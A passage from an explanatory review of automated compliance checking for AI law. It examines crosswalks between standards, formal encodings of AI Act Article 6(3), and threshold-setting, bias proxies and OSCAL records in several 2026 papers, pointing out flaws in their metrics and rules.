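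Dhiman makes the general point that an organisation-level control does not automatically discharge a duty that applies to a specific system, and calls treating an ISO certificate as proof of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences". But the error is easy to make. One of Dhiman's own examples is a hospital tool that prioritises scans for radiologists, where documenting that the radiologist remains the decision-maker is supposed to discharge the Act's duty on human oversight. The document would show that the provider designed the tool that way, but not that radiologists have the time or the information to overrule it.

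Documents can also use the same term with different meanings. ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which need not involve harm to people, whereas the AI Act focuses on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Golpayegani and colleagues give this as one reason why ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 are not enough for the Act's risk-management requirements. AIRO draws on the related ISO 31000 standards as a stopgap, so it will need updating when the harmonised standard on risk management is published.

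Overlap also doesn't carry over from one link to the next. Suppose clause A requires bias testing and record-keeping, B requires record-keeping and staff training, and C requires staff training and incident reporting. A overlaps with B, and B with C, but A and C share no requirements. A program that followed both links might still present A and C as a match.

Stanford Law School's *Turning AI Governance Into Operational Infrastructure* presents the AI Life Cycle Core Principles (AILCCP), a graph with more than 500 links among 37 principles, 48 controls, 43 standards, 18 risks and 10 phases of an AI system's life. Most of the links lead to a principle, such as transparency. Two standards linked to transparency may require quite different things, so the graph is better for finding relevant standards than for showing that one can replace another. The graph also shows that eight of the principles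 have no linked standard.

Each standard can link to at most five principles, and the 43 standards have 215 links, which is exactly five each. It would be surprising if every standard had five relevant principles, so the editors may have added some links just to reach five. Each control supposedly maps to its top three principles, which would give 144 links for 48 controls, but Stanford Law School reports 187. Software could flag both patterns, but a person would have to find out what caused them.

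### How accurate are crosswalks?

High accuracy figures for crosswalks can be meaningless, as Farinha found on rechecking the AppSec Core model. Earlier papers had compared the model's automatically generated links with two outside sets of references and reported 100% and 97% agreement. When Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, agreement was still 98% and 97%.

The measure was far too loose. It counted two items as agreeing if their links shared any of the model's ten domains, and each item's links covered about half of them. Two random sets of five domains out of ten have none in common only once in 252 tries, so random links would "agree" more than 99% of the time. Under a stricter measure that required both items to have the same closest objective, agreement fell to 20% and 10%.

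Farinha's curated links did better. Of 138 pairs of items that a NIST framework treats as related, 43% had the same main objective, compared with 9% of shuffled pairs, so the curated links clearly contain real information. But this result somewhat overstates their quality, because Farinha had used an earlier run of the same check to correct some of the links, and nobody else has independently reviewed them. An accuracy figure for a crosswalk, even "97%", is hard to interpret without knowing what a random crosswalk would score.

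Language models make crosswalks much faster to produce, but the results vary by model. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five models compare the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other policy documents. The models rated similarity from 0 to 5 under 15 headings, such as red-teaming and incident sharing. They disagreed most about content authentication, which includes watermarking.

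Three human experts also scored two of the document pairs. They mostly agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average, a large error on a scale where 3 means partial overlap and 5 means nearly identical. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models. All five models tested were open-weight and some were fairly small, so the strongest current models may well do better.

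### Checking a language model's links

Another way to limit these errors is to have conventional software check each link a language model proposes. *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) describes a compliance checker with this as an optional feature. The checker covers 26 requirements from two security standards (ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework), the British certification scheme Cyber Essentials, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The paper leaves the AI Act for future work.

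AspisAI's validator accepts a link proposed by a language model only if both requirements exist in its database, the relationship type is on a permitted list, and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. It flags any other link as a probable hallucination. The validator always returns the same result for the same link, although the model may propose different links each time.

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues haven't yet benchmarked AspisAI's language model, so their main results don't measure how well it proposes links. They tested the rest of the system on a simulated energy company, where it gave the expected verdict in all 11 evaluations and found all three gaps they had planted. These perfect scores show little more than that the software works as designed, because the same author wrote the rules, the evidence and the correct answers.

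Of seven links in AspisAI's own crosswalk, four matched NIST's references exactly, and the other three pointed to neighbouring controls in the same part of the ISO standard. A validator that required exact matches would therefore flag those three as probable hallucinations, while one that allowed neighbouring controls would also accept links to the wrong neighbour. New standards, where companies most need help, are also the least likely to have published references.

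The team also ran AspisAI on real security data from Prometheus, an open-source monitoring tool. AspisAI rated 8 of 10 controls compliant and found two gaps: unsigned software releases and known vulnerabilities in software that Prometheus depends on.

AspisAI gives a verdict of "compliant" if the evidence satisfies all of a rule's conditions, "partial" if it satisfies only some, and "non-compliant" if it satisfies none. Missing evidence counts as a failed condition, so a company can't pass by leaving fields blank. But a company that has done the work and submitted no evidence also gets "non-compliant", when "undetermined" would be more accurate.

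One rule requires an approved access policy and multi-factor authentication that covers at least 90% of a company's accounts. The simulated company reported 95%, and AspisAI counted that pass towards three standards. This saves a lot of work if 90% is enough for all three, but if one of them required multi-factor authentication for everybody, the company would be recorded as meeting a standard it was breaking. AspisAI also doesn't verify the 95%. When the team tried to trick it, it accepted evidence that a company had declared but not substantiated, so a company at 60% could pass by typing in a higher number.

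## How is a clause translated into a formal rule, and how accurately?

Software can use linked text to find the right clause, but it needs a formal rule to draw a conclusion from that clause. Legal clauses are hard to translate into such rules mainly because they have many exceptions. They also describe what people must do, which may differ from what people actually do.

### Exceptions and duties

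Laws often state a general rule in one sentence and an exception in the next. In ordinary logic, however, the conclusion of an if-then rule holds whenever its conditions are met, no matter what else is true. If a programmer copies both the general rule and the exception as ordinary if-then rules, the software will classify a system covered by the exception as both high-risk and not high-risk.

A programmer can avoid the contradiction by writing every exception into the general rule. This works for a short clause, but the encoded rule soon looks nothing like the text, and the programmer has to rewrite the rule for each new exception.

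Many legal rule languages instead use defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. Each sentence of the law gets its own rule, and a separate list specifies which rule takes priority when two conflict. Legal drafters already mark these priorities with phrases such as "notwithstanding" and "by derogation from". If the legislature adds an exception, the programmer adds one rule and records its priority in the list.

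Formal rules need extra notation to express duties. Article 6(4) of the AI Act requires a provider who considers its system exempt from the high-risk category to document that assessment. If a programmer wrote this as "if the provider considers the system exempt, then the provider documents its assessment", software would infer that the document exists. Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, avoids this with operators, usually O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permitted that". It treats a prohibition as an obligation not to do something. A rule that ends in "[O] document the assessment" establishes only the duty, so software can compare the duty with the facts and find a breach.

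Formal Contract Logic (FCL) combines these operators with defeasible rules. *Facilitating Automated Compliance Checking of Processes against Safety Standards* (Castellanos Ardila, 2019) explains that FCL can express an exception as a permission, because a permission to do something removes any duty not to do it. FCL also distinguishes duties that end when someone violates them from duties that continue afterward. SB 53's 15-day reporting duty presumably continues, since the state still wants a late report. An encoding in which the duty ended on day 15 would count one violation and then no longer require the report.

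### Article 6(3) of the AI Act as three rules

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not every system for those uses is high-risk. The text as amended in July 2026, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, has three layers. Article 6(2) makes Annex III systems high-risk. Article 6(3) then exempts those that pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption applies where the provider intends the system to do any of the following:

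- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to an Annex III use

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

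Using only the first of the four conditions, the rules are:

```
r1:  Annex III system                            ⇒  high-risk
r2:  Annex III system + narrow procedural task   ⇒  not high-risk
r3:  Annex III system + profiles people          ⇒  high-risk

priority:  r2 beats r1
           r3 beats r2
```

The other three conditions would each get a rule like r2, with the same priority. The priorities come from the wording of the text. Article 6(3) opens with "By derogation from paragraph 2", which puts r2 above r1, and the sentence on profiling opens with "Notwithstanding the first subparagraph", which puts r3 above r2.

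One hypothetical recruitment tool finds duplicate job applications so that a recruiter doesn't read the same one twice. Another sorts applications into folders by predicting how long each applicant would stay in the job. This is profiling, although the tool's provider describes the sorting as a narrow procedural task.

| | Duplicate finder | Folder sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Does r1 apply? | Yes | Yes |
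| Does r2 apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Does r3 apply? | No | Yes |
| Winning rule | r2 | r3 |
| Result | Not high-risk | High-risk |

If the programmer forgot to enter "r3 beats r2", the software could not settle the conflict over the folder sorter, and a typical defeasible logic would draw no conclusion about the sorter.

Whether r2 applies depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, while r3 depends on what the system does. A program could reasonably take its input for r2 from those documents, but they might not mention the folder sorter's predictions.

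The documentation duty in Article 6(4) applies when the provider *considers* its system exempt. A programmer could easily use r2's conclusion that the system isn't high-risk as the trigger instead, since a provider should consider such a system exempt. Under that encoding, the folder sorter's provider, which wrongly believes its system is exempt, would have no duty to document its reasons.

Keeping each of the four conditions as a separate rule is useful because the European Commission can add to, change or delete them without a new law. The July 2026 amendments added a similar chain of rules for AI in products. An AI system that only serves purposes such as convenience or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

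### When nobody has recorded a fact

If the folder sorter's record doesn't mention profiling, the software has no basis for applying r3, so r2 prevails and the result is "not high-risk".

This result depends on how the software treats missing information. A closed-world assumption treats anything missing from the record as false, while an open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The language often determines which assumption applies. OWL, a standard language for ontologies, makes the open-world assumption, and SHACL, the constraint language that Golpayegani uses to classify high-risk systems, makes the closed-world one. Baimuratov and Turygin (2025), in *Representing Normative Regulations in OWL DL for Automated Compliance Checking*, identify the open-world assumption as the main reason researchers have avoided OWL for compliance checks. They argue that OWL can give the same answers as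 a closed-world language if someone explicitly declares which records are complete. They prefer OWL because its software can explain its conclusions and find redundant or contradictory rules.

Under the closed-world assumption, missing evidence that a duty was met counts against the company, as it does in AspisAI. But when a clause depends on a fact that the company would rather not mention, such as profiling, a missing record counts as a pass.

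A safer version of r2 would also require evidence that the system does not profile people. If that field were empty, r2 would not apply, and r1 would make the system high-risk. This version puts the burden of proof on the provider, which Article 6(3) doesn't explicitly do. But that seems a fair reading of the Act as a whole, because Article 6(4) requires the provider to document why it considers the system exempt and to show authorities that documentation on request.

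### What the different languages do

The main languages do different jobs, and a project may need several of them.

| Language | Main job |
|---|---|
| LegalRuleML | Records rules and competing interpretations of them, in a format that different programs can exchange |
| PROLEG | Applies rules and exceptions to the facts of a case and displays the reasoning |
| OWL | Defines terms and works out which things belong to which category |
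| SHACL | Checks whether records in a graph satisfy constraints |
| SPARQL | Searches a graph for records that match a pattern, such as a violation |

LegalRuleML doesn't draw conclusions by itself. As Baimuratov and Turygin note, it isn't tied to any particular logic, so another program has to translate its contents into one, such as a defeasible logic.

PROLEG began as a model of how Japanese civil law assigns the burden of proof. Its designers kept the language small so that lawyers could follow it. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) gives the example of a financial institution that uses customers' personal data for marketing with their consent. One customer withdraws consent, but the institution wants to keep using that customer's data. PROLEG draws a diagram in which solid arrows connect a rule to its conditions and dotted arrows connect it to its exceptions.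 A mark in each box shows whether that element succeeded or failed. The withdrawal defeats the consent, and the diagram shows that the continued processing is unlawful.

Ontology projects usually look for violations directly. *DAOnt* (Leyva-Sánchez, Linde et al., 2026) presents an ontology for the EU Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products such as smartwatches and industrial robots. Its SPARQL queries cover one duty, one permission and one prohibition. The prototype checked six invented contracts in milliseconds and found the violations, but people or language models still have to judge terms such as "undue" delay.

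One of the printed queries doesn't match the law, however. The Data Act requires a manufacturer to give customers the data from their own devices on request. The query reports a violation if a customer has requested data and the manufacturer has no recorded act of providing data, but it doesn't check that the act involved the same customer or the same data. A smartwatch maker that had once sent data to anyone would therefore pass the check even if it refused every other customer.

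*Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) separates legal interpretation from programming. Compliance staff write and approve a structured record for each duty, specifying what it applies to, what it requires and how serious a breach is. A compiler then turns the record into a SHACL constraint, and the same record always produces the same constraint. Users combine these blocks into profiles, such as one for the EU and one for the US.

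Their test case is an AI system that allocates computing time to research groups. One fairness constraint compares the hours *a* and *b* that two groups receive:

disparity = |*a* − *b*| ÷ max(*a*, *b*)

If one group gets 100 hours and the other 70, the disparity is 30%, which violates any limit below 30%. Sharma and Kunkel rightly call this formula illustrative, since choosing it is a decision about what fairness means. In 24 runs on handmade cases, the constraints detected the planted failures. One record with a missing explanation failed the EU profile but passed the US and Chinese ones.

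They also point out that a SHACL constraint can fail silently because it applies only to the type of record it names. If the constraint is for records labelled "Decision" and the system labels its records "Allocation", the software checks nothing and reports no violations.

### The precedent in functional safety

Engineers who build safety-critical products have worked on this translation problem for years. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, aims to prevent harm from malfunctioning electronics. Many of its hundreds of requirements cover which steps engineers take, in what order and with what documents. Castellanos Ardila translated parts of the standard into FCL. A program called Regorous can compare these rules with a model of a company's planned engineering process and report any violations.

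The translation used templates for seven structures that recur throughout the standard, one of which is the table of recommended methods. Engineers must normally use a combination of the listed methods, but they may use others if they give a rationale. In FCL this becomes a duty to use the listed methods and a stronger permission not to, which applies once someone has attached a rationale and an expert has verified it. The software checks that the verification is on record, but the expert has to judge whether the rationale is adequate.

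Finding these structures and writing the templates took three people ten five-hour sessions, or 150 person-hours, not including translating the whole standard. Typing errors made some early rule files unreadable to the checker.

The rules printed in the thesis also contain slips that would not stop a program from running. ISO 26262 has four classes of injury severity, from S0 to S3. The rules for severe and fatal injuries both have S2 as their condition, so S3, the worst class, leads to no category. Another rule creates a duty to "atach" a rationale, but the rule that makes an expert verify the rationale applies only when someone has "attached" one. Software treats the two spellings as unrelated actions, so the duty to verify might never arise.

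A follow-up thesis, *A Safety-centered Planning-time Framework for Automated Process Compliance Checking* (Castellanos Ardila, 2021), measured how much of this work could be reused when a standard changed. It tested the risk-analysis phase of ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices. Between 89% and 96% of the material, depending on the type of material, was reusable for the 2012 version, but only about 60% for the 2019 version. The thesis also reviewed 41 studies of compliance checking for software processes. Researchers still did most of the formalisation by hand and used 14 different languages to represent requirements. Only 19 of the studies used industrial data.

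Practitioners surveyed for the thesis were willing to try the method but hesitated over its formal parts. In a case study on space software, the thesis describes formalising a standard as "an intimidating and fairly sophisticated task".

These results are encouraging for feasibility and reuse, but they don't measure how often the rules give the right verdict. ISO 26262 is also a fairly favourable case because many of its requirements name a specific step or document.

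### Translation by language models

Language models could do much of this work in minutes. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* tests this on Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the grounds on which an organisation may lawfully process personal data. The researchers gave a custom version of ChatGPT-5 one fixed prompt, with instructions to find the relevant recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) and related articles, combine them into one detailed rule, restate it in if-then form and then write a program. The program was in Prolog, the language on which PROLEG is based, because language models are better at Prolog. Converting it to PROLEG was a separate step.

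Legal experts compared the English if-then rules with the GDPR and a professional commentary. PROLEG specialists checked the code for faulty syntax, mismatched terms and gaps in the logic. Another team wrote test cases and ran them. The study reports the legal experts' findings in detail but doesn't separately list what the PROLEG specialists found, so it gives more evidence about the accuracy of the English rules than of the code.

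| Type of error | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Structural: uneven sub-rules | Included the requirement that people can withdraw consent, but omitted the one that a request for consent be clear and distinguishable |
| Structural: misplaced conditions | Added the GDPR's general principles to the rule on contracts, although they apply to all processing |
| Structural: redundant conditions | Listed "data is processed" as a condition in some rules but not others |
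| Semantic: oversimplification | Treated consent as never freely given if a service depends on consent to unnecessary processing, which the GDPR makes only one factor among several |
| Semantic: incomplete inference | Described when contract-related processing is unlawful, but left out processing before a contract that the person never requested |
| Semantic: invented wording | Added the phrase "without an EU legal mandate" |
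| Semantic: narrowed meaning | Limited "vital interest" to life and physical integrity |

Some of the structural errors may never change the result of a compliance check, but they make the rules harder to maintain and to compare with the law. The semantic errors are more serious. For example, the oversimplified rule on consent would classify some lawful processing as unlawful.

The last error in the table is debatable. The legal experts objected to the model's narrower meaning because they think "vital interest" can include private property. But Recital 46 of the GDPR describes this ground as protecting an interest essential for someone's life, and the prompt told the model to consult the recitals. Another panel of lawyers might well have accepted the model's version.

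The model also gave slightly different results when the researchers repeated the same prompt on the same text. It consistently found the most important related provisions, but the number and order of the others varied. Two companies using the same model could therefore end up with different rules. For consent, the model missed two relevant articles, on automated decisions and on transferring data abroad. It would be safer to have the model draft the rules once, have experts correct the draft, and keep the approved version fixed until the law changes.

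The study covers one article and one model and doesn't count errors, so it identifies kinds of mistakes without showing how common they are. Newer models may make fewer of them. For building codes, Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues cite 95.2% precision and 100% recall, achieved by I-SNACC, a 2023 system that combines language processing with logic to check building designs. That means about one in twenty of its findings was wrong, but it missed nothing it should have found.

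This level of accuracy probably wouldn't carry over to the GDPR or the AI Act. A typical building rule, from Baimuratov and Turygin's examples, requires classrooms to be at least 3 metres high in buildings for up to 300 students. It contains two numbers and no exceptions, whereas applying the GDPR can require someone to judge whether consent was "freely given".

### Which errors can testing and review catch?

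Errors in formal rules differ greatly in how easy they are to find.

| Error | Can testing catch it? | Can expert review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule doesn't run | Yes, on the first attempt | Yes, but software is quicker |
| The rule runs but misstates the text | Only if a test case happens to expose the mistake | Often, if the expert can follow the formal version |
| The rule presents one defensible reading as the only one | Not if the expected answers assume the same reading | Only if the reviewers look for other readings |

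When a rule runs but never applies, its output looks the same as a pass. Sharma and Kunkel's mislabelled records would have this effect. This is much worse than a rule that doesn't run, which does little harm because it gives no verdict. Every rule should therefore have at least one test case that is supposed to violate it.

A small set of rules can be tested thoroughly. The three rules for Article 6(3) produce only eight combinations of facts, and a lawyer could write the right answer to each in a few minutes. Adding the other three conditions raises the number to 64, which is tedious but manageable.

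Larger rule sets have too many combinations to test them all, so the result depends on who chooses the test cases. To expose the flaw in the smartwatch query, a tester needs a case in which a manufacturer sent data to one customer and refused another. A programmer who overlooked this possibility when writing the query will probably overlook it again when writing the tests. It is better for the tests to be written by someone who works from the law and hasn't seen the code.

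Expert review has a different weakness. Lawyers usually review English, while the computer runs code. In *SmaRT Visualisation of Legal Rules for Compliance*, Seppälä, Ceci and colleagues describe an editor in which legal experts rewrite financial regulations in a restricted form of English. They acknowledge that this simplifies interpretation but doesn't ensure that the formal version means what the expert intended. One of their rules requires a market operator that operates a trading venue to publish certain information. Operating a venue is the condition and publishing is the duty. If the code swapped them, a lawyer who saw only the sentence couldn't notice, so Seppälä and colleagues propose showing the formal rule as a diagram. The GDPR study has the same weakness. A single prompt produced both the English rules and the first version of the code, and the lawyers could have approved a correct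 English rule while the code contained a different one.

Rule r2 for Article 6(3) illustrates the third error. It exempts any system that performs a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. But the article exempts systems that pose no significant risk, and then applies this exemption where a system meets any of four conditions. It is unclear whether meeting one condition is enough or the system must also pass a separate test of significant risk.

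The difference matters for a tool that checks whether applications for disability benefits include all the required documents and rejects those that don't. This is arguably a narrow procedural task, so the tool is exempt if one condition is enough. But a mistake could leave someone without income, so the tool would probably fail a separate risk test.

The wording slightly favours treating one condition as enough. So does the Commission's duty to delete a condition if this proves necessary to maintain protection, because deletion would matter less if a separate risk test already caught the dangerous systems. But if the four conditions alone decide the outcome, the opening sentence about significant risk adds very little. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by February 2026, but they were still a draft in July, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026),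 a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this problem, because whoever writes the expected answers has to choose a reading first. A lawyer might also approve r2, since it is a reasonable interpretation. Having two teams encode the article separately is more likely to reveal the problem, because software can run both versions on the same cases and list any with different results. If both readings are defensible, LegalRuleML can store both. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a checker should return "undetermined" for the benefits tool and identify the sentence that causes the disagreement.

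## How do vague requirements become pass-or-fail tests?

A formal rule can leave a vague term for a person to interpret, but an executable test has to return pass or fail. Whoever writes the test must therefore replace the term with something a program can measure.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the problem with vague rules in 1958, using a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, which somebody has to decide because the wording doesn't resolve them. He later called this feature of language "open texture".

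Article 15 of the AI Act is vaguer than the park rule. It requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". A credit-scoring model that does no better than a coin toss clearly fails, but you can't tell from the text whether a model that is right 80% of the time is accurate enough.

### Metric, threshold and test set

Suppose a bank wants to test its credit-scoring model for accuracy. It first needs a metric, a way to turn the model's performance into a number. If 700 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid their loans, a model that predicts repayment for everybody scores 70% on the share of predictions that are correct, but zero on the share of defaulters it identifies.

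The bank also needs a threshold (the lowest score that counts as a pass) and a test set (the cases on which it measures the model). A model that does well on borrowers from an economic boom may do much worse on borrowers from a recession.

Article 15 supplies none of these. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which requests harmonised standards for the Act, narrows the choice only slightly. It defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task and treats statistical accuracy as one possible metric.

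### Calculating a threshold

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 automated checks for generative AI systems, derived mainly from Articles 9 to 15, in an attempt to make these choices openly. The checks run before release, at release and while the system is in use.

| Module | Checks | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | Where training data and reference documents came from |
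| Output monitoring | 5 | Bias in generated text, and whether the text carries a machine-readable mark |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | Whether people review the system's actions |
| Robustness testing | 9 | How well the system resists attacks |
| Risk registry | 8 | Changes that call for a new risk assessment |
| Audit logging | 7 | Whether records are complete and secure |

Some of these checks need no threshold. One compares a digital fingerprint of a chatbot's reference documents with the fingerprint from the last risk assessment, so it detects any change. Robustness does need a threshold, and Paul and Nandy calculate it as follows:

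threshold = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerance)

The floor is a minimum based on the state of the art. The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is how far performance may fall below that claim. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to a system that resists 85% of attacks.

| Floor | Claimed baseline | Tolerance | Threshold | Result for 0.85 |
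|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.87 | Fail |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.82 | Pass |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 | Pass |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Pass |

The system is equally robust in every row, but a provider can turn a fail into a pass by declaring a larger tolerance or claiming less. Claiming less hurts sales if customers see the figure, but nothing similar discourages a provider from declaring a larger tolerance.

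A threshold set by subtracting a tolerance from the baseline tests whether a system still performs as its provider claimed. This fits another part of Article 15, which requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. Only the floor tests whether the level of performance is appropriate, so most of the legal question depends on where it is set. Paul and Nandy suggest taking the floor from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. But a benchmark measures how well current models perform, which may not be good enough for advice about loans.

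The software also checks that the threshold is no lower than the floor. The formula already guarantees this, so the check can only catch a threshold that somebody entered by hand.

Paul and Nandy don't claim that their numbers come from the law. Their software records the floor, baseline and tolerance with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them, which is much better than hiding a number in a script. Unfortunately, they don't give the values they used in their own case studies, and those values can change the result. In one test, attackers got a chatbot to give prohibited advice 8% of the time, which Paul and Nandy count as a failure. The chatbot resisted the other 92% of attempts, so it would have passed at the 0.87 threshold in the table's first row.

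The size of the test set also matters. That test used 200 attacks, so a measured rate of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.05 in either direction. An unchanged system could fail at 0.87 one week and pass the next week on a fresh set of attacks.

### Proxies for bias and oversight

Bias is especially hard to measure in generated text, because there is no single outcome to compare between groups. Paul and Nandy use eight proxies, which are measurable features of the text that stand in for bias, such as how cautious the advice is, how often it hedges and how difficult it is to read. The software sends the chatbot the same request many times, changing only a detail such as the customer's age band, income, nationality or gender. The chatbot fails the check if any of the eight features differs between groups by a statistically significant amount.

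Under this rule, a provider could pass by testing less, because even a large difference may not reach statistical significance with few requests. With a huge number of requests, the software would flag differences too small to matter.

A difference also isn't always bias, since financial advice to a 75-year-old should often be more cautious than advice to a 25-year-old. The chatbot in the case study failed on three of the eight features, most strongly on how it framed risk and how firmly it made recommendations. Some of those differences may have reflected good advice, and someone would have to read the answers to find out.

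The oversight check depends just as much on how "detect" is defined. The chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day, and its operators reviewed a sample of 50. The software calculated how many they would need to review to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, and found that 50 was far too few. If "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% of answers are bad, 59 reviews would be enough, so 50 is only slightly too few. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the operators would need about 370. The paper doesn't specify the calculation, but its description of 50 as "far short" fits the second meaning better.

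### How well did the checks match a human audit?

Paul and Nandy compared their software with manual audits by lawyers and engineers. The software found all eight confirmed problems in the chatbot, a high-risk system that advised on a regulated subject, and all four problems in the other system, which wrote marketing copy. Auditing the chatbot manually took 72 hours of work. With the software, the audit took 18 hours, including 14 that people spent reviewing the problems the software had flagged.

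That is a large saving, and the division of labour seems sensible. But two systems are a very small sample, and Paul and Nandy don't say whether they wrote the checks before or after they saw the auditors' findings. Software adjusted to find eight known problems will naturally find them. They also report coverage of Articles 8 to 15 as "43/43", which means only that the software covers all 43 of their own criteria. They acknowledge that other gaps surely exist, such as how detailed the logs of an unpredictable system should be.

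Three of the four findings about the marketing system cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which bind high-risk systems, but the paper classifies this system as limited-risk. Only the fourth finding, that its output carried no machine-readable mark, concerns a duty that the Act places on it. The framework assumes that someone has already determined a system's risk category, but it evidently doesn't use the category to skip checks that the law doesn't require.

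The paper also describes three of the problems as triggering penalties. Two of those problems fall under Articles 9 and 14, which don't apply to a system like the chatbot until December 2027.

### Recording the choices in OSCAL

An auditor must find a threshold before disputing it, which is hard if every company stores its tests differently. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is NIST's standard format for security requirements and the results of checking them. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for the US government, requires it. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending OSCAL to AI and describes six types of OSCAL document, called models.

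| Model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of requirements, called controls |
| Profile | The controls that apply in a particular situation, such as credit scoring under the AI Act |
| Component definition | How a tool or part of a system implements the controls |
| Assessment plan | What to test, when and against which criteria |
| Assessment results | The outcome of each test, with values and times |
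| Plan of action and milestones | How the organisation will fix each failure |

Their list leaves out OSCAL's system security plan, which describes how a whole system implements its controls.

OSCAL lets users attach extra properties to a control, and the paper defines 16 for AI. Several specify the test itself, including the metric, the threshold and whether a score must be above or below it. Others specify when the test runs and whether a failure stops the process, produces a warning or is only logged. Four link the test to the company's risks, remedies, objectives and policies, so an auditor can trace a failed fairness test back to the risk it was meant to control.

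For vague requirements, the most useful properties record the reason for a threshold, the remaining risk the company accepts, and whom it consulted.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried it on a medical-imaging system and a credit-scoring model. Ugarte's company maintains the accompanying software. For the imaging system, they report how many results the software produced but not the scores. They give full results for the credit model, which used a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. Disparate impact is the ratio of one group's rate of some outcome to another's, so 1 means the rates are equal.

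| When | Check | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Balance between the two credit outcomes | 0.429 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Disparate impact by gender | 0.818 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Disparate impact by age | 0.286 | 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender gap in the model's predictions | 0.012 | 0.10 (maximum) | Pass |

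The thresholds are at least visible, so readers can question them. The recorded reason for the gender threshold is the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline from 1978. Under that rule, officials generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination. The guideline has no legal force in the EU and wasn't written for lending. The paper gives no reason for setting a much looser threshold for age than for gender, though the age test still failed.

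The accuracy threshold is weak. A balance of 0.429 means that 300 of the 1,000 applicants were bad credit risks and 700 were good ones. A model that approved everybody would be right about 70% of the time, which is roughly the pass mark, and would have no gender gap because it would treat all applicants identically. This useless model could therefore come very close to passing both checks on the trained model, or pass them if the test data had slightly more good risks.

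### How one dataset can pass and fail

For gender, the paper's table gives a disparate impact of 0.818, which passes. But the text gives a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

A "positive" is whichever outcome the program counts. Since 30% of the applicants were bad credit risks and both of these rates are close to 30%, the program was almost certainly counting bad risks. If so, 64.84% of the women and 72.32% of the men were good risks. The pass-or-fail result depends on which rates go into the ratio, and in what order.

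| Definition | Calculation | Result | Verdict at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bad-risk rate ÷ higher bad-risk rate | 27.68 ÷ 35.16 | 0.787 | Fail |
| Women's bad-risk rate ÷ men's | 35.16 ÷ 27.68 | 1.270 | Pass |
| Women's good-risk rate ÷ men's | 64.84 ÷ 72.32 | 0.897 | Pass |

The four-fifths rule compares rates of a favourable outcome, such as being hired, so the calculation using good risks matches it most closely, and its result passes comfortably. The calculation that gives 1.270 makes no sense, because its score would improve if the data labelled more women as bad risks. A program could easily make that mistake if its formula put women's rate in the numerator and its data coded a bad risk as 1.

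None of these definitions gives 0.818, which may come from a different part of the dataset or a different way of grouping the applicants. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues designed their properties to make such choices visible, but none of the 16 properties specifies which outcome counts as positive, which group's rate is the numerator or which records to include. Two companies could use the same control, metric name and threshold on the same data, and one could pass while the other fails. Adding a field for each of these choices would be an easy improvement.

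The paper also has a smaller inconsistency in its threshold. The printed policy file requires a gender ratio of at least 0.80, while the results table requires one above 0.80. A ratio of exactly 0.80 would therefore pass under the policy file but fail under the table.

### Mapping articles to benchmarks

Companies don't have to invent every test, because researchers have already built hundreds of benchmarks for language models. A benchmark comes with a metric and a test set, though it may not measure what the law requires. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) matches existing benchmarks to the AI Act.

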